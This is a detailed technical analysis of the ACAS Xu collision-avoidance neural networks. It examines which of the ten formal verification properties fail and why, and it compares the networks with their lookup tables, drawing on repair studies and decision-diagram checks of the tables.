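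A real threat doesn't seem to fully explain the five failures. Two aircraft on a collision course in this box meet after 44 to 56 seconds, depending on their speeds and distance. On the five networks that fail, the aircraft lose vertical separation within 1 to 40 seconds, before they meet. Property 2 holds on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), where vertical separation lasts for 60 seconds or more, so the ownship will already have passed the intruder when it ends. These results fit a sensible response to danger, but the property also holds on N(1,1), which handles aircraft that are already at the same height, and danger should count at least as much there. A threat 44 seconds away might also justify starting a weak turn, but hardly ranking COC below all four turns.

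Boniol and colleagues also report failures of property 2 after COC in a related table, although their version of the check can't be used to determine whether COC came last. Of all the property 2 violations, these five are the hardest to justify as intended behaviour.

### Properties 3 and 4 with a minute to spare

Properties 3 and 4, which rule out COC for an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, fail only on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), the three networks that the 2017 paper left out. Boniol and colleagues complain that the paper checked its properties on only some of the networks "without a clear explanation", but simple arithmetic is enough to find a plausible reason for leaving out these three.

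In property 3, the aircraft fly towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. In property 4, they fly in the same direction, and the ownship is 200 to 500 feet per second faster. The last row of the table applies if both aircraft keep flying straight.

| | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which the gap closes | 1,940 to 2,400 ft/s | 200 to 500 ft/s |
| Time until the ownship passes the intruder | 0.6 to 0.9 s | 3 to 9 s |
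| Distance between them after 60 s | at least 114,600 ft | at least 10,200 ft |

On the three excluded networks, the aircraft have about 60, 80 or 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation. In property 3, they pass with one well above the other and are about 19 nautical miles apart by the time their heights match. A turn would achieve nothing, so COC is reasonable. COC is also reasonable in property 4. The margin is smaller, but by the time the heights match, the slower aircraft is nearly two miles behind the ownship and still falling back.

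COC also seems to be a common output for these inputs. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on verification, presents a tool that searches the inputs one piece at a time, where each piece corresponds to one on-off pattern of the network's units. On each network that violates property 3 or 4, the tool found a violation in the first piece it examined. For property 2, it had to search 10,000 pieces to find violations in most of the failing networks.

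The same arithmetic applies to the twelve networks that have these values of τ but a turn as the previous advisory. COC would be reasonable there too, yet both properties hold. Persistence explains this well. In every encounter in the two boxes, the aircraft are on course to pass far closer than 4,000 feet horizontally, so after any turn the penalty on COC applies throughout both boxes. The networks advise COC only where there is no turn to continue and a long time remains before the heights match.

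The arithmetic does not explain why the cutoff is between 40 and 60 seconds. With 20 seconds of vertical separation left, the aircraft in property 3 would be at least 37,000 feet apart by the time their heights matched, but N(1,5) never advises COC for them. One possible reason is that τ is only a forecast. If one aircraft suddenly climbs or descends, the heights may match much sooner, and at this range there would be no time to react. How much forecast error to allow for is a matter of judgement.

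The tables that Boniol and colleagues examined satisfy properties 3 and 4 for every previous advisory, which raises another doubt. The tables may assign the lowest cost to a turn even with a minute left. But the result may also mean little, because the input regions these properties cover are so small that they can contain very few of the tables' grid points.

The arithmetic supports the exclusion whether Katz and colleagues planned it from the start or made it after seeing counterexamples.

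### Treating property 2 failures as defects

Several later papers use property 2 as a plain safety requirement. Some of them are about repair, which means changing a trained network to meet a property it violated. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, chose property 2 because more networks violate it than any other property. They repaired all 34 networks they found violating it, which matches the corrected count for the networks tested in 2017.

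Property 2 is a good choice for testing repair methods. Boetius and colleagues tested, among other things, whether repair is faster when the verifier returns the first counterexample it finds or when it searches for the most serious one. Property 2 gave them 34 networks of the same size, a precise requirement and a reliable way to check each repair. Taking the first counterexample was faster on most of these networks, and that result would be just as valid if the property had no connection with aviation.

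*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) describes 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe and the other nine as safe. There are also 36 networks whose previous advisory is a turn and nine whose previous advisory is COC. In the 2026 results, 35 networks violate at least one property when each property is tested on the networks that Katz and colleagues chose for it. Without property 2, only two networks remain, N(1,9), which violates property 7, and N(2,9), which violates property 8. The claim that most of the networks are unsafe therefore rests almost entirely on violations of property 2 that the people who wrote it considered acceptable.

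Repairing a violation of property 2 also need not change what the aircraft does. Leino and colleagues correct a network's scores but keep its best advisory wherever the properties allow it, and property 2 always allows it. The correction moves COC up from last place, but the network still advises the same turn for the same distant intruder, so any danger from that turn remains.

Leino and colleagues argue that the order of all five scores matters, not only which one comes first, because ACAS Xu combines several sets of scores before it chooses an advisory. But the system adds up the scores themselves, not their ranks. The invented example below adds up the scores for two intruders, and its first row repeats the scores from the earlier example.

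| | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder | 18 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Second intruder, on the left | 2 | 30 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 31 | 10 | 55 | 13 |

COC is the best advisory for the second intruder, but the high COC score for the distant one makes the total favour weak right. Suppose a repair raises the distant intruder's strong right score from 5 to 19. COC no longer has the worst score for that intruder, so property 2 holds at this input, but the total still favours weak right. Lowering the COC score to 3 instead would also satisfy property 2, and it would change the decision to COC. Leino and colleagues leave out property 1, the only one of the ten that limits the size of a score, arguing that exact scores often mean less than their order. That reason is doubtful for a system that adds scores together.

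Enforcing the properties can also have unwanted effects. Leino and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one called ART, using 5,000 random inputs for each network. The networks that ART produced gave the same advisory as the originals on only about 94% of the inputs, even for the nine networks that already counted as safe. Leino's method left the advisory unchanged on every test input. ART enforced other properties as well, so property 2 may not have caused the changes, and a changed advisory isn't necessarily worse. The original training data are not public, so the comparison measures agreement with the original network and not with the table. Boetius and colleagues, who also lacked the data, compared each repaired network with its original on more than 24 million inputs, leaving out the counterexamples, which the repair was meant to change. Neither comparison shows whether aircraft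 would fly more safely with a repaired network.

A paper can also misstate the property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method for estimating how likely a network is to give an unsafe output. It describes property 2 as a ban on COC being the best advisory, and counts an output as unsafe when COC has the lowest score. Under this definition, a network is unsafe whenever it tells an aircraft to fly straight on past a slow intruder ten miles away, which is the most sensible advice. If the experiments use this definition, their "unsafe" probabilities measure how often the network gives that advice.

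Researchers who want to repair a fault that the designers recognised could use property 8 on N(2,9), where the network's output differs from its table, but they would then have one test case instead of 34. They could also keep property 2 but exclude intruders within about 7 degrees of the nose, where continuing a turn is defensible. How many of the 34 networks would still fail depends on where their violating inputs lie.

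## Which violations were errors of the network in copying its table?

The violation of property 8 on N(2,9) is the only one for which Katz and colleagues report that network and table disagreed. Outsiders can't compare network and table for the other violations, because the table that the networks copied isn't public. Evidence about those violations has to come from related tables, how the networks learned their scores, and checks on similar systems.

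### The counterexample to property 8

In property 8, the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, at least 135 degrees from the nose. The two headings differ by less than 6 degrees, both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second, and the distance between them is at most 60,760 feet. The ownship is in a weak left turn, and 100 seconds remain until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network must advise either continuing the turn or ending it.

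Such an encounter can be dangerous, but the danger isn't urgent. Suppose the intruder is 60,000 feet directly behind and flies at 1,200 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 600. The intruder catches up after 100 seconds, just as the aircraft reach the same height. If the ownship holds its weak left turn for another ten seconds and then flies straight, it will be more than 14,000 feet to one side by the 100-second mark, so a strong turn would add nothing useful.

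Reluplex took about 11 hours to find the counterexample to property 8. Katz and colleagues don't print its five input values or the network's advisory, which must have been strong left, weak right or strong right. The difference matters because strong left only sharpens a turn already under way, whereas a right turn takes the ownship back towards the intruder's side. The team already knew of the fault from simulations. The tables that Boniol and colleagues examined satisfy property 8, which fits the explanation that the network copied its table incorrectly.

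Despite the planned retraining, the public N(2,9) still violates the property. It is less clear whether the team retrained a private copy. In their 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues describe several further rounds of training, but they give reversals and split alerts as the reasons and present checking the networks with Reluplex as future work. Those networks also have a different layer size, so they are not repaired versions of the public ones. Any retrained network would need a fresh check. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from a network and retrained the rest, they saw scattered changes of advisory across the input space, because a weight in an early layer affects every later score.

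One counterexample to property 8 is a confirmed error, but others may not be errors. The table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, which may lie outside the property's box. The table's headings are probably 9 degrees apart, for reasons given below. If so, an intruder whose heading differs by 5 degrees gets the scores computed for 9 degrees, although the box ends at 5.7 degrees. An advisory that the property forbids could be appropriate at 9 degrees, and a network that copied the table perfectly would then violate the property.

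### Property 7 on N(1,9)

Property 7, which forbids strong turns, covers every permitted input of N(1,9), so the nearest grid point is always inside the property's box, which makes the test simpler than for property 8. If the table has no strong-turn advisory at any grid point for this τ and previous advisory, every counterexample on N(1,9) is a copying error. Otherwise, each counterexample has to be compared with the table individually.

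Katz and colleagues had no counterexample to compare with the table because their search timed out. The best available evidence is that Boniol's tables satisfy property 7 when the previous advisory was COC, although they violate it after some turns. Julian and colleagues observe that the region of strong turns shrinks as τ grows, because the aircraft have more vertical separation. A strong turn that appears at τ = 100, with no earlier turn to continue, is therefore more likely to come from the network than from its table. We can conclude only that the violation is probably a copying error, because Boniol's tables differ from the one the network copied.

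### How training produces such errors

The training data consist of the table's scores at its grid points. Julian and colleagues trained the single large network for four days, going through all 120 million points 1,200 times. Each of the small networks in the 2018 paper took about two hours to train. They then measured accuracy on the same grid points, so their figures show how well the networks reproduce their training data. The figures do not measure accuracy between grid points.

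Training a network to minimize the squared difference between its scores and the table's does not ensure that it picks the same advisories. In many situations the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them, and squared error treats this the same as an equally small error that leaves the choice unchanged. One could instead train the network only to pick the right advisory, but then the scores, which the system also uses, would lose their meaning.

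Julian and colleagues chose a compromise, an asymmetric loss. With low scores counting as good, it has the form

L = Σ w(a) · (Q̂(a) − Q(a))²

where Q(a) is the table's score for advisory a, Q̂(a) is the network's, and the sum runs over the five advisories. The weight w(a) is larger when the error pushes towards a wrong choice. This happens when the network makes the best advisory look worse than it is, or makes one of the others look better than it is. The extra weight on the best advisory is four times the extra weight on the others, because there are four others for each best one.

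The numbers in the following example are invented. The three advisories left out score much worse than those shown and have no error. The weights are 8 for a harmful error on the best advisory, 2 for a harmful error on another advisory, and 1 for a harmless error.

| | Weak left | COC | Advisory | Plain squared error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10.0 | 10.5 | weak left | | |
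| Network A | 10.4 | 10.2 | COC | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| Network B | 9.5 | 11.1 | weak left | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Network A has the lower plain squared error because its scores are closer, but its advice is wrong. With the weighted version, network B has the lower error. In practice, where the table advised a turn, the single network trained with plain squared error gave the same advisory 72–74% of the time, compared with 90–94% for the one trained with the asymmetric loss.

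The loss reduces errors near boundaries but doesn't eliminate them. The single large network's typical score error was about 0.9 points, which is small compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 18 but easily enough to move a boundary. For example, the scores for weak left and COC are equal along the line where the system switches from one to the other. If the gap between them grows by one point for every 500 feet from that line, an error of 0.9 points in the gap puts the network's line 450 feet from the table's, and the network gives the wrong advisory between the two lines.

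Errors can also arise far from any boundary. The table's extra penalty on COC after a turn applies only within a band of positions and stops abruptly at its edge. A network is a continuous function, so a small one has to use much of its capacity to approximate the jump. Julian and colleagues found that their networks reproduced the band poorly, especially far from the ownship, and got the scores wrong in many other places too. When they removed the penalty from the training data, even the scores at close range improved.

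This could explain the fault in N(2,9). The previous advisory there is weak left, so the penalty applies. With 100 seconds remaining, the four turns probably have similar scores, so when the penalty stops COC from having the best score, a small error could decide which turn replaces it. But nobody has shown that the counterexample lies in or near the band. The penalty can't explain the violation on N(1,9), because the previous advisory there is COC and the penalty never applies after COC.

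The asymmetric loss also had a drawback. It favors networks that make the best advisory look a little better than it is and the others a little worse, which widens the gap between their scores. A wider gap makes the onboard system's adjustments to the scores less likely to change the decision. A network could therefore match the table's advisory at every grid point and still advise something different in use. Julian and colleagues dealt with this by applying the adjustments to the table first and using the resulting best advisory in the loss. The ten properties involve only raw outputs, so checking them would miss this kind of error.

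### How often network and table disagree

The 2018 paper gives an overall error of 2.02%, the share of grid points at which the network's best advisory differs from the table's. Decision trees, the main alternative that Julian and colleagues tried, were wrong on more than 6% even at sizes up to 100 MB. Errors are much more common when the second-best advisory must match too. In the earlier paper on the single network, Julian and colleagues report that the best two advisories, in order, differed from the table's at 23.83% of grid points.

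These figures are for the single large network, while the violations are in the 45 small ones. Julian and colleagues expected the split to reduce accuracy somewhat, since a network trained on only one value of τ can't learn from the others, but they judged the loss to be small.

In 2026, Boniol and colleagues tested five of the public networks, the first for each previous advisory (presumably N(1,1) to N(5,1), which all have τ = 0). They compared each network's advisory with the one in their own tables, and counted the entries where the table's advisory is COC separately from those where it is a turn.

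| Network | Agreement where the table says COC | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
| N(1,1) | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| N(2,1) | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| N(3,1) | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| N(4,1) | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| N(5,1) | 98.22% | 59.87% |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that the networks are weakest where correct advice matters most. They are right that an average can hide this. If COC made up 95% of the entries, N(1,1) would agree with the table on 95.7% of them overall, and that figure would hide its disagreement on more than 40% of the entries where the table advises a turn.

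The figures are also far below the 90–94% of the earlier work, and the size of the networks is unlikely to be the only reason. Boniol's tables differ in size from the one that the networks copied, and the grids probably don't match either. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), which looks for regions where a network's answer should not change, tested one of the 45 networks and reports 2,662,704 inputs with known labels for it. Multiplied by 45, this is 119.8 million, which matches the 120 million grid points of the table in the papers by Julian and colleagues. The count for one network is also exactly 41 × 41 × 1,584, so the table very likely had 41 values for each of the two angles, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced.

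Boniol's tables have 39 values for each angle and cover ten values of τ, not nine. 2,662,704 isn't a multiple of 39, so it can't have come from a complete grid of that kind. Boniol and colleagues describe their tables as certified and cite the 2020 standard for ACAS Xu, whereas the networks were an early prototype in 2017. At least part of the disagreement may therefore come from changes the designers made to the table after the networks had learned from an older version. Even if the grids matched, the scores might not, because Julian and colleagues updated the scores in their own table partway through their work.

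Two details of the test add to the uncertainty. Boniol and colleagues don't say whether they compared each network only with entries for its own value of τ. If they used all ten values, they tested the networks on situations meant for other networks in the set. Every mismatch also lowers the figure equally, though advising weak left where the table advises strong left is a much smaller mistake than advising COC.

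The 57–70% figure is thus evidence that the public networks are a poor substitute for Boniol's tables, but weak evidence about how well they copied the original table. Someone with that table could settle this quickly by running the same five networks on it.

### When a small change of input changes the advisory

A robustness test checks whether the advisory stays the same when the input changes slightly, and it can be run without the table. But if the advisory changes, the cause may be an error in the network or a correct boundary between two advisories.

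Suppose a simplified table has one input, distance, with grid points at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 feet, and advises a turn at the first two and COC at the others. If every distance gets the advisory of the nearest grid point, the switch comes at 2,500 feet. A network that switches at 2,700 feet isn't clearly wrong, since nobody computed the right advisory for 2,600. A network that switches at 3,300 feet is wrong about the table, because it advises a turn at 3,000, where the table advises COC. A network that switches at 2,500 feet but returns to a turn between 2,900 and 3,100 makes the same error. A robustness test centred on 2,600 feet that allowed shifts of up to 800 feet would report a changed advisory for all three networks.

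In the five-point test of Katz and colleagues, the advisory at two of the points held for shifts of 0.025 and changed for shifts of 0.05. These shifts almost certainly apply to the network's rescaled inputs, in which the whole range of each input has a width of about 1. A shift of 0.05 then allows a change of about 3,000 feet in distance, 18 degrees in each angle, 55 feet per second in the ownship's speed and 60 in the intruder's, all at once. The 18 degrees is probably two steps of the table's angle grid. The table's advice may well differ between situations this far apart, so these two results give no reason to suspect an error. The other three points are more impressive, because the advisory held for shifts of 0.1.

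Katz and colleagues also describe a test that is less likely to flag proper boundaries. It uses two copies of a network to check that no two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, get scores that differ by more than a chosen amount. Near an ordinary boundary the scores change gradually even though the advisory switches at once, so the network passes. The network would still fail at the edges of the COC penalty, where the table has a real jump. The second copy also doubles the number of units that the solver must handle, and Katz and colleagues managed the proof only for small networks.

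Gopinath and colleagues came closer to a test for copying errors by using the known labels to decide where the advisory should stay the same. They grouped the 2,662,704 labelled inputs of one network into clusters of neighbouring points, splitting clusters until each contained only one advisory. This gave 7,100 clusters with more than one input. To stay away from the edges, they shrank each cluster's radius to the average distance of its points from the centre. They then used Reluplex to check, for the 40 densest clusters, whether another advisory could score as well as the expected one for any input inside, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

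Reluplex proved 18 clusters completely safe and found counterexamples in six. For another nine, it ruled out some of the wrong advisories but ran out of time on the rest, and for three it reached no answer. The paper doesn't account for the remaining four. The proofs cover only part of each cluster. Gopinath and colleagues built the clusters with straight-line distance, which Reluplex can't express, so they checked a smaller diamond-shaped region inside each one. In five dimensions, such a diamond fills only about 5% of the ball around it.

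The networks' developers then added the requirement that a counterexample have the same intruder heading and the same speeds for both aircraft as nearby inputs that the network handled correctly, so that only distance and direction could vary. Counterexamples remained in four of the six clusters under this condition. In the published examples, the network advised strong left instead of strong right twice, strong right instead of strong left once, and strong right instead of COC once.

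The developers accepted these errors as valid but called them "small-range or border cases" and didn't consider them important. That is fair for the swaps between left and right if they occurred where the two turns are almost equally good, as when an intruder is straight ahead. It is harder to accept for strong right instead of COC, unless the affected region is very small. The extra condition is also debatable. It makes the comparison with known labels cleaner, but real aircraft fly at speeds between the grid values, so the two clusters that dropped out may also contain errors.

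The study covers the densest clusters of a single network, where a network has the most examples to learn from. Errors in at least four of 40 such clusters suggest that small copying errors are common in the public networks. The study doesn't link any of these errors to the ten properties.

### Checking the space between grid points

A more systematic method divides the input space along the table's grid and checks the network over each whole box. Irfan, Julian and colleagues did this for ACAS sXu, a version of the system for small drones, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020). Their 50 networks are smaller than the public ACAS Xu networks, with five layers of 30 units, and were trained on a prototype table for those drones. They gave the table's advisory at 94.4% of grid points.

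The method first groups neighbouring grid points that have the same advisory, then covers each group with boxes whose outermost points all belong to that group. In the one-input example above, one box would run from 1,000 to 2,000 feet and another from 3,000 to 4,000. A network may switch advisories anywhere in the gap from 2,000 to 3,000 feet, but if it gives an advisory other than the group's inside a box, that counts as a disagreement.

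When the verifier found a disagreement, Irfan and colleagues divided the box into smaller ones and checked those, stopping when each side was 5% of that input's full range. They could then estimate how much of the original box was free of errors. The estimate is conservative because they counted the whole of a smallest box as erroneous if it contained even one error.

They excluded five networks for which the table always gives COC and sampled about 1% of the boxes for the other 45, a total of 36,375 boxes. In the median network, 99.66% of the checked volume was free of disagreements. The figure was above 95% for 41 of the 45 networks, and the lowest was 67.03%. Every network had some disagreements, which on average took up about 2.3% of the volume, well below the 5.6% of grid points at which the networks were wrong. One would expect this if most errors lie close to the boundaries, because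 a wrong answer at a point on the face of a box adds little to the volume.

A result like the 67% would be hard to discover with ten hand-written properties. Checking a property reveals a copying error only if the error falls inside the property's box and breaks its condition. Comparing the network with the table over grid boxes reveals the error wherever it is, and nobody has to decide beforehand what the network should do, but this method relies on the table being correct everywhere.

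Engineers who build "safety nets" make the same comparison because they need a complete list of disagreements. A safety net keeps the table's entries for inputs where the network is wrong and uses the network for the rest. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version, built by Damour and colleagues in 2021 for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. Damour's team fixed τ at 0 and the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. They checked each box with a fast approximate tool, then used slower exact tools, including Reluplex, on the boxes it couldn't settle. The tools confirmed that the team's two best designs agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of the boxes. They could not confirm agreement on the rest, so some of those boxes may contain no error.

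Christensen and colleagues check their networks at every grid point, but not in between. Their horizontal system is a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu in which both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. It has 40 networks, each with just 53,792 grid points. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of these points on average, which leaves about 190 disagreements per network to store. Errors between grid points can't affect the advice, because the system moves every input to the nearest grid point before consulting the network. The public ACAS Xu networks take the raw input, so even a perfect score on the grid would leave the inputs between grid points unchecked.

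All of these methods need the table, but a simpler test could reveal some copying errors in the public networks without it. While looking for ways to compress the table, Julian and colleagues found that parts of it were close to mirror images of each other. If the whole table is symmetric in this way, a network that copied it correctly must give mirrored advice for mirrored inputs.

For property 7, the test is to take a counterexample on N(1,9), reverse the signs of θ and ψ, and run the same network again. If the first input gives strong left and the second gives COC, the network differs from a symmetric table on at least one of them. For property 8, the reflected input goes to N(3,9), whose previous advisory is weak right. Matching answers don't prove that a network copied the table correctly, because both may be wrong in the same way, and a mismatch right next to a boundary means little.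 Boniol's figures already suggest such a mismatch. N(2,1) and N(3,1) cover mirror-image cases, but they match the table on 96.58% and 92.30% of its COC entries, respectively. If that table is symmetric too, the difference must come from the networks.

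## Does the lookup table itself satisfy the properties?

Boniol and colleagues found that the tables of the 2020 ACAS Xu standard satisfy six of the ten properties after every previous advisory to which each property applies. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail after some previous advisories. The networks copied different tables, so these results are only indirect evidence about the originals.

### How to check every entry of a table

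There is one table for each previous advisory, with almost 90 million entries. Boniol and colleagues turned each table into a binary decision diagram, which works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Wherever two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation once and leads both branches to it. The check then takes four steps:

1. Number the grid values of each input and write the numbers in binary. Distance and the two angles take six bits each, and τ and the two speeds take four each, so 30 bits identify an entry.
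2. For each advisory, build a diagram that answers yes for exactly the entries where that advisory has the lowest cost.
3. Build one diagram for the property's input conditions and another for the advisories it allows.
4. Combine the diagrams to find entries that meet the conditions but have a forbidden advisory.

If the last step finds nothing, the property holds at every grid point. Any entry it does find is a counterexample.

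The diagrams stay small because neighbouring situations usually get the same advisory. Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values so that consecutive numbers differ in only one bit, which lets neighbouring entries share most of their path. Putting the questions in a better order also shrank the diagram for the table used after a strong right turn, from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The finished program for each table gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point, but takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB instead of 944 MB.

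### The results by previous advisory

The first five result columns are for Boniol's tables. The last column gives the current results for the public networks on which Katz and colleagues tested each property in 2017.

| Property | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Public networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails | holds on all 45 |
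| 2 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails | fails on 34 of 36 |
| 3 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds on all 42 |
| 4 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds on all 42 |
| 5 | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails | holds on N(1,1) |
| 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds on N(1,1) |
| 7 | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds | fails on N(1,9) |
| 8 | – | holds | – | – | – | fails on N(2,9) |
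| 9 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds on N(3,3) |
| 10 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds on N(4,5) |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties that Reluplex proved on networks do not hold in the tables. Property 5 fails in the tables only when it is extended to previous advisories that the original proof did not cover. That proof was for N(1,1), whose previous advisory is COC, and the property also holds in the table for COC. Properties 3 to 10 all hold in the tables for the previous advisories on which Katz and colleagues tested them. The only direct conflict between a network proof and a table concerns property 1, and that result is doubtful for reasons given below.

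The table may match the properties closely because of how Katz and colleagues chose them. They introduce the properties with a plot that colours each intruder position by the advisory it triggers, and they expect the advice to be uniform within each coloured region. They describe properties 5 to 10 as checks for consistent behaviour in a specific region. If they picked those regions from plots of the existing advice, it is unsurprising that the table satisfies the properties. Properties 5 to 10 would then describe how the system was already meant to behave rather than serve as independent safety rules.

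That origin would make the properties well suited to finding copying errors. Properties 7 and 8 fit this, since each fails on a network but holds in the table for the same previous advisory. The violation of property 8 is a confirmed copying error, and the violation of property 7 is probably one too.

### Properties 5 and 7

Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an oncoming intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, ahead and to the left. After a right turn, the table sometimes advises something else. But every situation the property covers is already a near mid-air collision (NMAC), because the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and Katz and colleagues wrote the property for τ = 0, when they are already at the same height.

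The aircraft also draw level within four seconds. Even a strong turn that starts immediately moves the ownship only about 40 feet sideways in that time. Because turning makes so little difference, the advisories may have similar scores, and a small penalty on strong turns could determine which one scores best. An aircraft already turning right may need only a weak right turn. This is a guess, because Boniol and colleagues do not report which advisory the table gives instead, but the failure is poor evidence that the table is dangerous.

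The failures of property 7 are harder to justify. After a weak turn, the table sometimes gives a strong turn even though the aircraft are forecast to stay vertically separated for a long time (τ = 100 seconds in the original property). In 100 seconds, a weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 150 degrees, which should be enough. Uncertainty in the forecast only weakly justifies the strong turn, because the forecast is just as uncertain after COC, when the table never gives a strong turn at this τ.

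It also seems odd that property 7 holds after strong turns, since a system that tends to repeat its previous advisory should continue them. The onboard adjustments that Julian and colleagues describe may be part of the explanation. They are made outside the table and discourage COC and weak turns after a strong turn, so the table alone might end a strong turn that the complete system would continue. If the 2020 system works the same way, property 7 could hold in the table after strong left and still fail in flight.

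### What did the study check for properties 1 and 2?

The results for properties 1 and 2 are identical, probably because the diagrams record only the winning advisory, which is not enough to tell the two properties apart. The original properties are conditions on the COC score, and Boniol and colleagues do not say which condition they checked instead.

The simplest substitutes for property 2 are "the table must advise COC" and "the table must not advise COC". The other results almost rule out the second. Property 6 requires COC when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away, more than 40 degrees off the nose and on a nearly opposite heading. The table satisfies property 6 after every previous advisory, and the region that property covers overlaps property 2's box. If "the table must not advise COC" also held after weak left, the table would have to both advise and not advise COC for the entries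 in the overlap. This argument assumes that both checks included the same value of τ.

"COC must win" is therefore the more likely condition. It requires COC to have the lowest cost, which is much stricter than the original property 2, where COC must only not have the highest. If Boniol and colleagues used the stricter condition, the "holds" results for weak left and weak right would mean that the original property 2 also holds at every grid point after those advisories, because the advisory with the lowest cost cannot also have the highest. A "fails" result would mean only that a turn has the lowest cost for some distant, slow intruder, and COC might still be the second-best choice.

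This pattern does not fit the idea that the system violates property 2 because it keeps its previous advisory. Persistence should produce turns after every kind of turn and favour COC after COC. Under this reading, though, the table sometimes starts a turn for a distant intruder when the aircraft is flying straight, but never continues a weak turn for one. Such a system could start a weak turn and cancel it a second later, which is the kind of split alert the designers tried to prevent.

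The extra penalty on COC does not explain the pattern either, because it applies after both weak and strong turns and never after COC. If the 2020 tables still contained it, they would probably advise some turns after weak left when the intruder is straight ahead. The designers may have removed the penalty or moved it into the onboard software, in which case we could not tell from the new tables whether it caused the networks' failures. Of the 18 public networks whose previous advisory is a weak turn, 17 violate property 2, and their violations could come from an older table, from poor copying or from both.

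Boniol and colleagues add that every counterexample is also a violation in the original tables, which contain the costs. If they compared the costs, property 2 does fail in the tables after COC and after strong turns, but comparing only the advisories would not be enough to show this. Even if they compared the costs, the result for property 1 would be uncertain, because its threshold of 1500 makes sense only on the cost scale of the table for which it was written.

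Boniol and colleagues wrote an eleventh property, which requires COC when the intruder is directly behind the ownship, at least 8,500 feet away, on nearly the same heading and no faster. The tables satisfy it after all five previous advisories. Property 6 and this eleventh property both overlap the box of property 2, so the tables are known to prefer COC in two parts of that box, at least for the values of τ that the checks covered. If a public network ranked COC last in either part, intended persistence would be a poor explanation.

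Anyone could search the public networks for such inputs. Katz and colleagues allow any linear condition on the inputs, including "the intruder is no faster than the ownship", although Boniol and colleagues present comparing the two speeds as an advantage of decision diagrams, since network verifiers typically work with simple ranges.

### What the check leaves open

Boniol and colleagues do not list the values of τ they used for each property, but they must have used different values for properties 5 and 7, probably the original 0 and 100 seconds. After COC, property 5 requires a strong right turn in its box and property 7 forbids strong turns everywhere, yet both hold. At the same τ, this would be possible only if the box of property 5 were empty, and it cannot be empty because the property fails after right turns.

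The choice of τ matters most for properties 3 and 4, which the public networks violate when the previous advisory is COC and τ is 60, 80 or 100 seconds. If Boniol and colleagues left out these values of τ, as Katz and colleagues did, their results do not show whether the table also violates the two properties there.

A property also holds automatically if its box contains no grid points. Property 8's box is unlikely to be empty. It spans about 11.5 degrees of heading, and 39 evenly spaced headings are less than 10 degrees apart, so at least one must fall inside. Its other ranges are wide. The boxes for properties 3 and 4 are less certain to contain a grid point, because they cover only 300 feet of distance. If the table's 41 distances run from 0 to about 60,000 feet, they are 1,500 feet apart on average. The spacing may be finer at close range, but one or both boxes could still be empty.

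Even when a box contains many grid points, checking only those points doesn't show whether the property holds for the inputs between them, because the grid point nearest to an input may lie just outside the box. A better check would widen the box to include every grid point that is nearest to some input inside it. Decision diagrams could handle this easily.

A more difficult problem is that ACAS Xu averages each advisory's scores across several possible situations, and the average can favour an advisory that is not the best in any of them. In this invented example, the system considers two grid points equally likely, and the strong turns, which are left out, score worse.

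| | Weak left | COC | Weak right | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid point A | 1 | 3 | 9 | weak left |
| Grid point B | 9 | 3 | 1 | weak right |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 5 | COC |

The table advises a turn at both grid points, but the system advises flying straight on (COC, "clear of conflict"). A property that bans COC would hold at both points but fail when the system is in use.

The version of the table is another source of doubt, because its grid does not seem to match that of the table the networks were trained to approximate. For one value of τ and one previous advisory, Boniol's tables have 8,979,984 entries, more than three times as many as the older table seems to have had. The two versions could plausibly agree on a property where the advice is simple, such as COC for a distant intruder well off to the side. Agreement is much less certain near the edge of a region, where a change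 in the costs or the grid can easily alter the advisory.

### Why an optimised table can give odd advice

Some advice looks odd because the designers chose to accept a small added risk of an NMAC in exchange for fewer alerts. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an alert and 10,000 for an NMAC. If nothing else matters, the best choice is to wait whenever waiting raises the chance of an NMAC by less than 1 in 10,000. The table will violate a property that requires a turn in every such situation, even though it is working as designed.

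Coarse grids can produce unintended advice. If the 39 directions in Boniol's tables are evenly spaced, neighbouring directions are more than 9,000 feet apart at the distances in property 2. The table may then use the same entry for an intruder about 4,600 feet to one side of the ownship's path as for one straight ahead. To limit such effects, the developers of the earlier table removed grid points mainly where the scores changed smoothly, but some effects remained. Julian and colleagues show a simulated encounter in which a network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC. They attribute this to the network's smoother transition between grid points.

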